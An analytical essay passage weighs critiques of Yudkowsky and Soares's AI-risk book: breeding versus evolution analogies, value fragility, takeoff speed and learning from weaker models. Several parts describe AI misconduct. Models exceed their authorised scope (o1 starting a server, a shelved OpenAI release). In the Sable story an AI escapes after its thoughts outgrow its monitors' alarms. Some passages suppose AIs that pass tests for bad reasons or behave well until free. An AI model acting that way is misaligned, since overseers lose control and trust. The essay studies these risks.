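In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argues that animal breeding is a closer match for AI training than natural selection is, mainly because people can deliberately shape how they train an AI. He asks what would happen if someone actively bred humans for friendliness and *corrigibility*, a willingness to accept correction. He thinks their descendants would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the full range of current human behaviour.

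The case for this analogy rests partly on breeders selecting for something they can see. One commenter under Christiano's post pointed out that nobody can observe "fitness" in an animal the way they can observe its size or docility. The commenter also noted that people with a lot of some trait often see it as a virtue and want more of it, as when altruistic people wish they were more altruistic. If the bred humans felt the same way about friendliness, thinking about their own values would make them friendlier. That would be the reverse of the sucralose story, in which greater intelligence leads a creature away from what it was selected for.

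Docility is also a much simpler target than the precise and complicated goals in many discussions of alignment. Breeders need an animal to tolerate handling and correction while they work on its other traits, but they do not have to specify everything it should value.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a critique of the book, also favours the comparison with breeding. It argues that Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong to judge human evolution by reproductive fitness. The equivalent in training is the reward signal, and an AI that cared about that signal in every situation would try to seize control of it, which no developer wants. In practice, the critique continues, language models learn behaviour suited to the situations they met in training, much as dogs adapted to the surroundings that people made for them. On this view, an AI that does not care about its reward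 is not a failure of alignment, and it is more useful to compare what breeders wanted from dogs with what they got.

That removes one confusing feature of the evolution analogy, but the danger remains, because an AI that pursues neither its reward nor what its developers intended is still misaligned. Dogs turned out well for humans partly because people could see what traits they were getting, and partly because no dog could ever have taken over.

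In Christiano's example, breeders who selected for intelligence as well as friendliness would eventually have to judge people cleverer than themselves. He therefore supposes that the smartest of the currently friendly humans run the programme, continuously and carefully, so that the judges are never much less intelligent than the people they judge. Even so, he thinks the programme would plausibly break down at some level "very far beyond current human abilities".

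He doesn't say what would go wrong at that level, but the earlier steps suggest two possibilities. Small errors of judgement could build up over many generations, as each slightly unfriendly generation chose the next. Or a generation might have options that none of its predecessors had, so that no test of the predecessors could show how it would use them. A defender of the book's analogy stressed the second possibility in 2025, arguing that developers cannot rehearse an AI's change from answering questions to being able to take over. Similarly, they could not test how a man would behave as emperor of the galaxy, because he would not believe that he was emperor.

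The breeding example suggests that people could develop AI well past human ability before its friendliness failed. It therefore does not contradict the book's thesis about superintelligence, which may well lie beyond that point. Whether people could use the time before failure to align later systems depends on whether lessons from weaker AIs carry over to stronger ones. Christiano presents his conclusion as "much more tentative" than Yudkowsky's, and even that may be too confident. Shah was "pretty uncertain" what would happen if people bred humans for corrigibility.

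### Stripes, pugs and unseen traits

The online resources for chapter 4 appear to contain no reply to the breeding example. A reader complained about this in 2025, and a MIRI staff member answered in a comment, warning that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had seen the answer.

The staff member answers that selection acts only on what the selector can detect. A tiger's bright orange coat stands out to humans, but deer and antelope have trouble telling orange from green, so the colour does not hurt the tiger's hunting. In the same way, an AI could develop almost any trait that its developers' tests do not detect. Dog breeders also start with a dog, whose possible variations are fairly well known, whereas an AI starts as something much less constrained. Even so, breeding pugs and bulldogs for flat faces also produced animals that struggle to breathe.

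The tiger example explains how a dangerous trait could escape notice, but not how likely such a trait is to exist. The pug example is slightly awkward because breeders could hear that pugs had trouble breathing and kept breeding them anyway. It illustrates the breeders' priorities more than the limits of selection, although a company that ignored warning signs because its product was selling would be just as worrying.

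The staff member had argued that many different AIs would pass any given test, most of them unlike what the programmers had in mind. The reader who had asked for the reply was not satisfied, and objected that gradient descent does not pick among those AIs at random. It strongly favors simple solutions, so the number of bad ones matters less than whether the simplest one is bad. The reader also cited evidence that training is more regular than chapter 4 implies. Researchers have found that the results of separate training runs can be connected by a continuous path along which the network keeps performing well. Others have found that models trained on different data develop internal representations so similar that one model can use another's without extra training.

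Those findings are evidence against the suggestion that repeating the same training might produce quite different preferences, but they do not show that the preferences would be good. If human raters consistently reward answers that merely sound right, even perfectly consistent training will produce an AI that aims to sound right. The reader agreed that the situation was terrifying, and thought the problem was that nobody knows which data would produce the desired behaviour. The staff member also thought nobody knows this, and considered it enough reason for alarm.

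This exchange is close to the discussion Christiano had asked for in 2022. He thought many of Yudkowsky's points about *generalisation*, the way a trained system behaves in situations unlike its training, were roughly right but much too loose to support a conclusion several steps later in the argument. He wrote that the relevant questions were subtle, and that researchers could learn a lot about them in advance but mostly did not yet know the answers. A reply that nobody knows how to choose the right data supports caution, but it is weaker support for the claim that everyone will die, because that claim requires a prediction about what the wrong data would produce.

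Christiano does not think good intentions will appear by default. He thinks an AI will learn an accurate model of the world more reliably than it will learn a habit such as "generally being nice". If developers train it on examples of what a person trying to be nice would do, he expects it eventually to learn to imitate the physical process that produced the examples, including the person's mistakes, because that predicts the data better than niceness does. He also doubts that people would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to pursue any reward function as hard as it could. Shah was less sure about niceness, and wanted to know more about how a given system was trained before guessing which it would learn.

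### Learned faces and learned values

Grace asks how large an error in an AI's values would have to be to cause disaster. People value different things, and probably still would after long reflection, so human values cover a region rather than a single point. If an AI's values fell inside that region, a future under its control would be no worse, from any one person's point of view, than a future under some other human's control. A larger region surrounds this one and contains values that are bad in themselves but that ordinary incentives can keep in check. Most people who are unusually cruel, for example, behave tolerably because it is in their interest. Grace expects this outer region to be smaller for very capable AIs, which have less to fear from punishment, but not to vanish.

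Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that "value is fragile", meaning that leaving a single element out of a description of what humans value could make the result worthless. Without boredom, for example, the best possible future might be one perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace replies that this shows only what happens when someone removes an element entirely. A human face would look just as wrong without a nose, but programs that learn faces from photographs don't leave out noses. She once saw a face made of neon green goo on a website of computer-generated portraits, but almost none of the faces there look obviously abnormal.

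Grace suspects that when Yudkowsky wrote about fragile values, the plan for giving an AI human values seemed closer to writing them down. A philosopher doing that from memory might forget boredom, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. An AI that learns from many examples makes different errors, which shrink with more data. Grace thinks that if an AI learned her values as well as such systems have learned faces, it might carry them out better than she does.

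She says the argument could fail for an AI that behaves well only until it is free to act on its own. Such an AI could do well on the training examples and still have almost any values. She thinks the remaining error could be very small if developers avoid creating such a system. The comparison with faces therefore depends on the assumption that the worst form of misalignment won't occur, and does not support that assumption.

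Another difference between faces and values is that a program that generates portraits has to produce a typical face, similar to the ones in its training data, while an AI that acts on its values looks for the best outcome it can reach, which may be unlike anything in its training data. The equivalent for image recognition would be to search all possible images for the one that a network rates most highly as a face. Such searches can turn up patterns that no person would recognise as a face. A network can therefore have a small average error on ordinary examples and still make a huge error at the extreme.

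Yudkowsky has given much the same answer. In a private comment that a MIRI colleague published in 2025, he explained that the book does not put much weight on the fragility of human values because present technology is too crude to get an AI's values that close to ours. He expects an AI that gets some of the terms roughly right in training but whose preferred outcome in new circumstances is very far from what its developers hoped for, rather than one that values love, happiness and novelty but forgets music. He thereby concedes the point about missing noses and makes a more pessimistic argument instead.

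Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about how alien AI minds will be. Yudkowsky expects them to understand many things that humans do not. Christiano thinks an AI might learn much of how to think by predicting humans, and might do science through reasoning and inquiry that humans would recognise. He also thinks AIs could transform the world just by being fast and cheap, well before they understood much that people don't. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares point to odd and unintended behaviour in existing language models, which companies trained first on an enormous amount of human writing and then to act like helpful people. These examples show that human data does not guarantee humanlike behaviour, but it is hard to say how deep the oddness goes.

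Whether training gives an AI unintended goals may also matter less than either side assumes. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* gives the example of image classifiers, which make mistakes no human would. Attackers can fool them with small changes to a picture that would not fool a person, yet they can still be reliable enough for practical use, even on images unlike those in their training. An AI with alien motivations might likewise behave acceptably. But the essay calls it extremely dangerous to rely on an AI smarter than humans to turn down power when its drives are so strange. Even one failure by an AI able to take over might be irreversible, whereas an image classifier that fails on one picture in a thousand may be good enough.

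### MacAskill's criticism and the replies

Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, reviewed the book on social media in September 2025. He thinks evolution is a fine analogy for giving lay readers the gist of AI training, or for showing that people do not automatically get what they trained for in new circumstances. But he thinks it is a bad guide to how hard alignment is.

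He points out that developers try to make AIs keep their intended goals in unfamiliar situations, whereas natural selection was not aimed at producing creatures that would go on maximising their descendants in unfamiliar environments. Developers can watch an AI in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to trip it up, and use *interpretability* tools, which reveal part of what is happening inside a network. They can correct an individual mind throughout its training, while natural selection could only act on random variations in genes. They can also train an AI away from wanting to spread or gain power, desires that natural selection strongly favoured.

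He also rejects the argument that relies on most possible goals being bad for humans. Most directions in which someone could fire a gun would miss the target, but we can't infer from this that a person who aims will miss. One MIRI researcher agreed that the number of bad goals proves nothing by itself. The researcher's argument also requires that developers aim badly.

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, objected that MacAskill had misread chapter 4. He argued that Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution and several examples from AI only to show that the relation between training and preferences is complicated and poorly understood. That alone would justify concluding that fools should not attempt alignment. To reach their stronger conclusion, they add that some complications are hard to spot or fix, and that some may appear only after an AI has thought for a long time, reflected on itself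 and changed, or built other AIs. As support, Gillen cited a sentence in the chapter saying that if every complication showed up early and had an easy solution, Yudkowsky and Soares would be warning only about what happens "if any fool builds it".

On this reading, the analogy is about what a single run of gradient descent will produce. MacAskill's differences do not bear on it because they concern the whole development process, including what people do after looking at the results. They amount to claims that developers can find and repair the complications, and Gillen thinks the strange behaviour of existing models shows that current methods do this badly.

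Another researcher replied that Gillen was being too strict. The researcher said that companies look at intermediate results and make changes while training AIs, and that few readers of a popular book would have taken "training" to exclude this. The researcher did not remember Yudkowsky and Soares explaining carefully what happens when people step in during training. Gillen answered that a reader could work it out from the claims that strange goals are hard to detect from behaviour and that repairs often fail in new situations.

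Gillen's account of the chapter's structure seems right, and it makes the argument stronger than the version MacAskill criticised. But it also makes the argument depend less on evolution. Natural selection has no means of looking for complications and fixing them, so its failure is no evidence about how well people will do when they try. The argument then depends on how good people's methods are, and the differences MacAskill points out are relevant to that question.

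In MIRI's reply, a staff member similarly argued that the analogy with evolution was never meant to show by itself that alignment will fail, and restated the case without it. In this version, a process that selects for success tends to produce a mind with many competing drives, which happen to balance in a way that gives good performance in training. The staff member argued that existing models show signs of such drives, and that companies' fixes seem to suppress the symptoms without removing the cause. A model that behaves well in English may therefore stop doing so when the user switches to Portuguese.

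The reply also addressed MacAskill's view that existing AIs are imperfectly but not catastrophically misaligned. It argued that the main problem arises as an AI becomes more capable and finds options that nobody anticipated or trained for, because its drives have to lead to good choices among those as well. This answers Grace's point about small errors too, since a small difference in values could become a large difference in outcomes once an AI has many more outcomes to choose from.

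The MIRI researcher who had written about aiming badly conceded more, accepting that the evolution analogy has limited value and that careful developers could make an AI somewhat robust to new circumstances. Reading MacAskill also changed the researcher's mind about whether every powerful but imperfectly aligned AI would cause a catastrophe. A nearly corrigible AI might let people correct its remaining faults. But the researcher did not expect the company that builds the first AGI to concentrate on this. The remaining dispute is less about natural selection than about how careful AI companies will be.

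### Two findings from September 2026

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Chapter 3 would lead a reader to expect this sort of result. It occurred even though OpenAI had every commercial reason to prevent it and years of experience in training models to follow instructions.

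However, an AI can exceed its authority without having a goal of its own. It may pursue its assigned task too hard, as o1 did when it started the server. That would be evidence of strong goal-directedness and of a failure to learn the limits its developers wanted, but not of a hidden aim that conflicts with theirs. It also fits Grace's prediction about the market, since a model that oversteps is a worse product and OpenAI held it back. Her mechanism works only when the fault is visible before release, as it was here.

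Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier. In the model's system card, the developer's report on its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment as "low". This rating would count against chapter 4 if the chapter meant that training always produces dangerous goals at once. The rating is easier to reconcile with MacAskill's view that developers can shape an AI's behaviour and check the result. But it comes from the company that sells the model, and an AI that understood its situation might pass the same tests for bad reasons. The level of risk also depends on a model's abilities, not only its goals.

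Neither finding shows what a superintelligence would want. Together they make it harder to believe either that training reliably gives developers what they asked for or that developers' efforts make no difference. In the same month, two leading companies using similar methods reached quite different judgements about their newest models.

### Verdicts on the objections of 2022

The only reply found to the breeding example came from a MIRI staff member speaking mainly for themselves, so "answered outside it" is generous. The verdict on generalisation is also debatable. Christiano objected to the confidence of the prediction, and MIRI's staff have not justified that confidence, though they have given reasons to fear what training might produce.

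| Objection | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grace: useful AI may need only weak pseudo-agency | Answered in the text | Chapter 3: training on hard problems reinforces persistence |
| Grace: buyers have reason to avoid AI that pursues goals too hard | Unanswered | No reply found |
| Grace: pressure toward coherence may be slow or lead nowhere | Dropped | Chapter 3 argues from training instead |
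| Grace: many AIs may have only short-term goals | Unanswered | Persistence within a task does not imply long-term aims |
| Grace: human values may not be fragile | Dropped | Yudkowsky says the book puts little weight on fragility |
| Grace: learned values may be close enough, as learned faces are | Answered outside it | Values that fit the training data may still favour terrible outcomes elsewhere |
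| Christiano: breeding is a closer analogy than natural selection | Answered outside it | Selection leaves traits alone if the selector cannot detect them |
| Christiano: the reasoning about generalisation is too loose | Unanswered | Replies support caution but not confidence |
| Christiano: AI minds may not be so alien | Answered in the text | The book gives examples of strange behaviour in models trained on human writing |

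## Whether AI would become superhuman suddenly or gradually

Developers have a better chance of finding and correcting unintended goals if AI passes through many intermediate stages on the way to superintelligence. In the List of Lethalities, Yudkowsky expected AI to gain abilities suddenly. The book leaves this step out of its argument, and critics disagree about whether the other steps are sound without it.

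The speed also affects how people should prepare. Scott Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that if AI becomes superhuman suddenly, whoever builds the first such system controls what happens next, so it is very important to get the technical details right beforehand. The slower the change, the more it matters whether people can steer governments and companies through a long series of new technologies.

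### Four ideas that people run together

People on both sides often slide between four different ideas:

- An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback process in which AI improves AI, the improved AI does so again, and the gains keep growing.
- A *fast takeoff* is a rapid, sharp rise from below human level to far above it, whatever causes it.
- A *discontinuity* is a jump from one system to the next that is much larger than the earlier trend would lead anyone to expect.
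- *Rapid continuous progress* means that each system is only somewhat better than the one before, but new ones arrive quickly.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay from the same community, tries to distinguish discontinuities from fast but continuous progress. Both should be distinguished from the feedback process called an intelligence explosion, which the Alignment Forum's reference page *intelligence explosion* defines by an AI's "fast, consistent returns" on work it puts into improving its own thinking. An AI that only helps with AI research does not meet this definition.

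A simple model shows why. Suppose AI's help produces one unit of improvement, and each improvement makes possible another that is *r* times as large. The total is 1 + *r* + *r*² and so on. If *r* is one half, the total never exceeds 2. If *r* is 2, the successive gains are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and they keep growing for as long as *r* stays above 1. How fast the gains come depends on how long each round takes. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a feedback loop in software from one in chip technology. A round of software improvements might take weeks, but a round of chip improvements would take longer because better chips need factories to make them.

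An intelligence explosion can therefore happen without a discontinuity. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring three to five years' worth of progress, though he gives much larger explosions a 10 to 20 per cent chance. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* describes a faster version, in which hundreds of millions of AGIs make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. There could also be a discontinuity without an explosion. One person in the debate over the book imagined researchers working out the algorithm used by the human neocortex and running it in a huge data centre that a company had built for something else. The resulting system could be far ahead of the previous one, even though human researchers had made the discovery.

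### Christiano on self-improvement and chimpanzees

In 2022 Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky, arguing that AI would probably improve itself mostly by doing research and development much as humans do. He expected AIs to get better at this gradually, with no crucial threshold at which one becomes smart enough to improve itself. He also thought that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it would be able to greatly speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky seemed to him to expect extremely fast self-improvement before AI could make superhuman contributions to anything else. Christiano added that if Yudkowsky did not expect this, Yudkowsky's arguments about the alignment problem humans have to solve appeared to be wrong.

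He also denied that training done at low intelligence has to transfer across a drastic leap to high intelligence. He argued that developers can keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually increases, and that no foreseeable way of building AI requires one big transfer. He thought Yudkowsky was misapplying an analogy with primate evolution.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) had already argued about primates in one of the MIRI conversations, where Yudkowsky responded to a 2018 essay by Christiano. Yudkowsky argues that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of what makes a human brain work but far less than 10 per cent of humanity's effect on the world. He infers that a small change in design can produce a mind that is useful across a far wider range of problems. Christiano's essay argues that natural selection did not favour animals for their ability to build power stations, so a chimpanzee's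 uselessness at such work doesn't show that a nearly human mind must be useless. Companies do try to make AI useful, so he expects its usefulness to rise more smoothly.

Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. Humans were not selected for nuclear engineering either, he said, yet natural selection produced a mind general enough to learn it. I think each of them is partly right. Humans show that such a design exists and is close to a much less capable one. But how natural selection reached it is poor evidence of how companies will, since they sell the intermediate products and look for improvements at every stage.

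Christiano's "slow takeoff" would still be fast by everyday standards. He defined it as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at around 5 per cent a year until everyone suddenly died.

He also argued that smooth progress in technology can have abrupt effects. An hour before the first nuclear reactor, at the University of Chicago, sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to. Similarly, an AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts. The reactor shows how a small change matters when it takes *r* past 1, but it is also an example of people approaching a threshold safely. Enrico Fermi's team took measurements as the reactor grew and could predict when the reaction would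 sustain itself. They could do that because they understood the physics, and nobody has a comparable theory for AI.

### Sable's sixteen hours

The book contains little about fast takeoff. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for Asterisk magazine, counted two sentences on it, both in the introduction. Yudkowsky and Soares show more of how they picture the change in the story in chapters 7 to 9. A company called Galvanic leaves its new AI, Sable, to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable benefits from three technical advances, one of which lets it reason in long lists of numbers instead of words. During the night its concepts change so much that alarms trained on its earlier thoughts stop working, and it finds a way to escape. It considers making itself much smarter but decides it can't yet, because it hasn't worked out how to align a smarter version with its own aims.

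Yudkowsky and Soares therefore tell a story in which humanity loses without a prior intelligence explosion. In the online supplement, they call rapid self-improvement decently likely, but their argument doesn't depend on it. They need only assume that AIs will keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, quickly or slowly. Thresholds matter to them because people may get little warning. As they put it, hominids took millions of years to get halfway to the moon and two days to travel the rest.

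This is a change from their earlier case. *IABIED* (2025), a review on the blog Bayesian Investor, recalls that they used to argue from "a pretty sudden foom", meaning an intelligence explosion. The new argument also makes Christiano's objection about self-improvement less damaging. However, the moon example is a fact about primates, and Christiano disputed in 2022 what primates can tell us about engineering. The example gives people a reason to act early, which is how the supplement uses it, but it provides no estimate of how sharp the change in AI would be.

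### Collier's review

Collier says she seriously worries about superintelligent AI, but she thinks the book makes a worse case for that worry than Yudkowsky's old blog posts, which she advises newcomers to read instead. In the older story, an AI improves itself uncontrollably, its values warp beyond recognition as it does so, and it becomes a single AI that can defeat all of humanity. Collier argues that Yudkowsky and Soares still rely on a fast takeoff but never defend it.

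Her main example is the claim that humanity gets only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence. In her view, this makes failure almost certain only if existing AIs are so different from the eventual superintelligence that we can learn nothing from studying them. She writes that if progress is continuous, even if relatively fast, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal". She thinks the evidence favours continuity. AI has improved along fairly predictable *scaling laws*, which relate its performance to the computing power and data used in training. It has also spent years between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein, a range that Yudkowsky once expected it to cross almost immediately.

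Collier also complains that new facts never seem to change the conclusion. One reason Chapter 2 gives for expecting alien values is that AIs are grown, so nobody can put ethics into them by hand. But Yudkowsky already expected alien values in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write AIs by hand. Collier thinks growing AIs from human writing may even make them less alien. The book's example of strangeness is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which flew into a jealous rage after failing to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier finds jealousy easy to understand, and notes that developers have made such open hostility very rare. She accepts that their methods may not work on much more capable systems, but thinks the book should have mentioned them.

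Collier thinks the omission also matters for policy. The book proposes outlawing ownership of more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. She argues that this proposal follows from a specific set of beliefs, including that the danger will come from one AI that no other system can contain.

In response to an earlier version of Collier's review, Yudkowsky said he does not believe his arguments depend on fast takeoff. Collier reports this in the revised version and disagrees. She finds it very hard to believe that, without some radical discontinuity, doom is certain or every attempt to prevent it must fail.

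### Harms's reply and what Collier took back

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He thinks an intelligence explosion is at least somewhat likely, but says one of the most useful things he learned from the book is that its core argument doesn't depend on one. AIs that improved slowly would still be opaque, have goals that nobody chose, and have reason to seek power. He notes that the book's story deliberately uses an AI that can't improve itself much until humans have lost control.

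Harms also treats how fast AI becomes superhuman as a separate question from how many AIs do. Several could do so at the same time, and the book mentions a scenario with thousands of superhuman machines waiting for the right day. He adds that continuous progress need not be slow. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the next few years, extended existing trends and arrived at an intelligence explosion. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with Harms in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and compared reading Collier's review to watching someone argue with a phantom.

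Harms compares the single attempt at superintelligence to deflecting an asteroid detected too late for a second try. Experience from earlier spacecraft launches is relevant, but if the deflection fails, everyone dies. He agrees that a long period with weaker AIs would help, because people could learn from failures at related and probably easier tasks. He does not count this as a second attempt at the real task.

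Collier agreed in the comments that the first version of her review had been inaccurate in calling an intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows". She explained that she had tried in several drafts to distinguish the various terms and had ended up with the most extreme one. She still maintained that the book needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems. She claimed only that gradual progress might make people safe, but pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares had promised to show that everyone would die.

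Her evidence was Sable, which she described as waking up overnight with new abilities and a new desire to escape. Another commenter pointed out that in the book, Sable's engineers, not Sable, introduced reasoning in numbers, and AIs had been thinking about how to avoid retraining since 2024. The commenter compared the three advances behind Sable to those that separate GPT-4 from GPT-5, and thought the story was only somewhat more abrupt than the most likely future. Collier accepted the correction about the engineers, but replied that Sable still develops a way of thinking that its makers did not anticipate and cannot read, and that no earlier model in the story could improve itself during training.

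I think Collier is right that the book's story about Sable has a sharp jump. But Yudkowsky and Soares could have had Sable gain the same abilities over six months and several releases, so the jump doesn't prove that their argument needs one. Harms agreed with Collier that the book does not establish that everyone would certainly die. By the end they were closer on this than their original posts suggest, but they still disagreed about whether gradual progress gives people more than one chance.

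### A year of study when AI doubles every four months

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled human would need. Anthropic (June 2026), in *When AI builds itself*, wrote that this length was doubling roughly every four months. Suppose a developer spends a year working out why a model that can handle 12-hour tasks misbehaves, and fixing it. At that rate, the length doubles three times during the year, so by the time the developer understands that model, the newest ones can handle 96-hour tasks, or twelve working days.

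| Time needed to find and correct a fault | Newest models when the work is done |
|---|---|
| One month | 1.2 times as far along |
| Four months | 2 times |
| One year | 8 times |
| Two years | 64 times |

Progress in this example is continuous. If an AI became able to overpower humanity at some particular task length, models at half and nine-tenths of that length would have come first. But any year-long study finished by then would have begun on a model at one-eighth of that length or less. Continuous progress guarantees that intermediate systems will exist, but people may still not learn from them in time, so Collier's inference doesn't follow as she first stated it.

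The example doesn't prove Yudkowsky right either. If AI helped with alignment research as much as Christiano expects, a study that now takes a year might take three months, and the newest models would then handle tasks only about 1.7 times as long as the models studied could. Developers could also hold back the next model until the study was finished. Task length doesn't measure danger, and a correction found on one model might still work well on another that handles tasks eight times as long. The claim that humanity gets only one attempt depends on whether such corrections would keep working on more capable models.

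Matthew Barnett raised a more basic objection in the discussion under Harms's post. He expects AIs to take over more and more of the world's work and decisions gradually, with no single decisive release. He compares this to genetically engineering humans, where each generation might be a little more capable and hold a little more power, but there would never be a moment when someone built "the superhuman". Developers could correct faults in each release, as they did with Sydney. If Barnett is right, there may be no first critical try. But people would need to keep enough control to make these corrections. One reply to Barnett was that the point of no return might come well before anyone noticed a takeover, because companies and governments would have become too dependent on AI systems to switch them off. In that case, people would have many chances to act, but their growing dependence would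 make them less willing to do so.

### What the figures from 2025 and 2026 show

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated the rise since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, nearly twice the earlier rate. Using data to September 2026, Epoch later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024.

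These figures favour Christiano and Collier on discontinuity. The pace changed once, around spring 2024, and has been fairly steady since. The figures also fit Harms's point that continuous progress can be fast, because the length of tasks doubled repeatedly while Epoch's index rose steadily. But an average over many tests can hide a jump in one ability, and a dangerous ability might rise late and quickly. The index also can't show what will happen once AI does most of the research.

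Anthropic has published figures closer to that question. In September 2026 it estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact percentage deserves some caution. The speed of the rise favours Yudkowsky's view, since it brings the feedback process he has long described much closer. But AI has been taking over ordinary research work piece by piece, and no single model suddenly began to improve itself alone, which favours Christiano's view.

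Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, but Claude's 26 per cent share of the work could hardly have produced one. If Claude did that share instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole would take 74 per cent as long as before, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace in this way, AI would have to do at least half of the work. The finding is good evidence that no explosion was under way in 2026, but weak evidence about what would happen if AI did 60 or 90 per cent of the work.

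### Verdicts on suddenness

The verdict on the chimpanzee objection is the most debatable. Yudkowsky answered the objection at length in 2021, but Christiano repeated it in 2022 with that answer in mind, and no newer reply is known. Collier's 2025 objection is included here because it renews the 2022 dispute.

| Objection | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: self-improvement will look like ordinary research, with no threshold | Dropped | The book's story does without an explosion before the takeover, and the supplement calls one likely but unnecessary |
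| Christiano: training need not leap from low intelligence to high | Answered in the text | The space-probe comparison puts the leap in the AI's circumstances, which change even if its training is smooth |
| Christiano: the primate analogy is misapplied | Unanswered | The supplement uses the analogy again without defending it |
| Collier: the argument needs a radical discontinuity | Answered outside it | The supplement and Harms argue that a slow rise would end in the same single attempt |

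## Whether weaker AIs can teach us to align stronger ones

Gradual progress would give developers many intermediate AIs to practice on, but this helps only if the lessons still hold for an AI that could overpower humanity. In *AGI Ruin* and again in TIME, Yudkowsky argued that nobody would be left to learn from a failure on the first critical try.

That argument leaves open how much people could learn beforehand. Yudkowsky's 30-year estimate for the work even assumes that they could learn a good deal without running a dangerous AI. Chapters 10 and 11 of the book give a fuller argument.

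### Probes, reactors and alchemists

In the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 10*, Yudkowsky and Soares define the task modestly, as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe. Jakub Kraus explains in his Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), that they compare the task with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security.

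A nuclear reactor can run away faster than its operators can respond, and the margin for error is narrow. Operators can control the reaction because a few of the neutrons, about 0.65 per cent with uranium-235 fuel, appear seconds late. If each generation of neutrons is 0.3 per cent larger than the last, growth depends on these late neutrons, so power climbs over many seconds. If each is 1 per cent larger, the reaction can grow without them, and power can multiply many times within a second. In computer security, designers also face an intelligent opponent who looks for the one rare case they missed, and with a superintelligence that opponent might be the system itself.

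These comparisons show that some engineering problems punish small mistakes severely, but people have solved problems of all three kinds. NASA's first two attempts to land on Mars, in 1976, both succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes get such things right the first time, and say this happens when they have a solid understanding of what they are building. Kraus objects that analogies can mislead when a technology has no clear precedent. He answers their list of ways superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons by saying that nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, while AI has so far developed from fairly harmless chat assistants.

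Chapter 11, titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science" (*Resources for Chapter 11*), is about whether AI companies have that understanding. Alchemists had recipes and practical skill but no theory for predicting what a new mixture would do. AI developers can likewise train a model until it behaves well on their tests, but they can't predict how it will behave elsewhere. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The company told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them well. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk adjusted its instructions and then complained that the problem was in the underlying model.

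Engineers can sometimes make a technology work without a theory of it. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for about a century before anyone had a science of heat and work, and although boilers sometimes exploded, engineers learned from the explosions. The comparison of AI with alchemy is alarming mainly because Yudkowsky and Soares believe that one such failure in AI would kill everyone.

### One jump and many tests

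In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano first objects that Yudkowsky conflates the claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano accepts the first claim and rejects the second.

An example shows why the second doesn't follow. Suppose a new parachute has ten parts, each with a one in five chance of a fatal flaw. Someone who jumps with it untested survives only if all ten parts are sound, a chance of about 11 per cent. Now suppose the makers first drop it many times from a tower with a sandbag attached, and find and repair every flaw in eight of the parts. The jumper's survival then depends only on the other two, so the chance rises to 64 per cent, even though this is still the first jump and a failure would still be final.

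For AI, Christiano points to toy models of alignment failures, standards of interpretability that researchers cannot yet meet, and unanswered questions in theory. *IABIED Book Review*, an assessment of the book's main arguments, describes one such toy model from 2022. Researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game called CoinRun, but always put the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the AI still ran to the end and rarely collected it. During training, getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same score, so the score could not favour the intended goal. Researchers learned this without running a dangerous AI, and the result suggests varying the coin's position during training as a remedy.

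Christiano does not expect experiments to settle everything. He thinks people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the biggest questions, because commercial failure will not force companies to solve alignment. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one much less. One reader suggested a position between his and Yudkowsky's, that even if researchers learned everything they could beforehand, they might prevent only the embarrassing failures and still face a later one that nobody could have prepared for.

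### Bob's trial dictatorship

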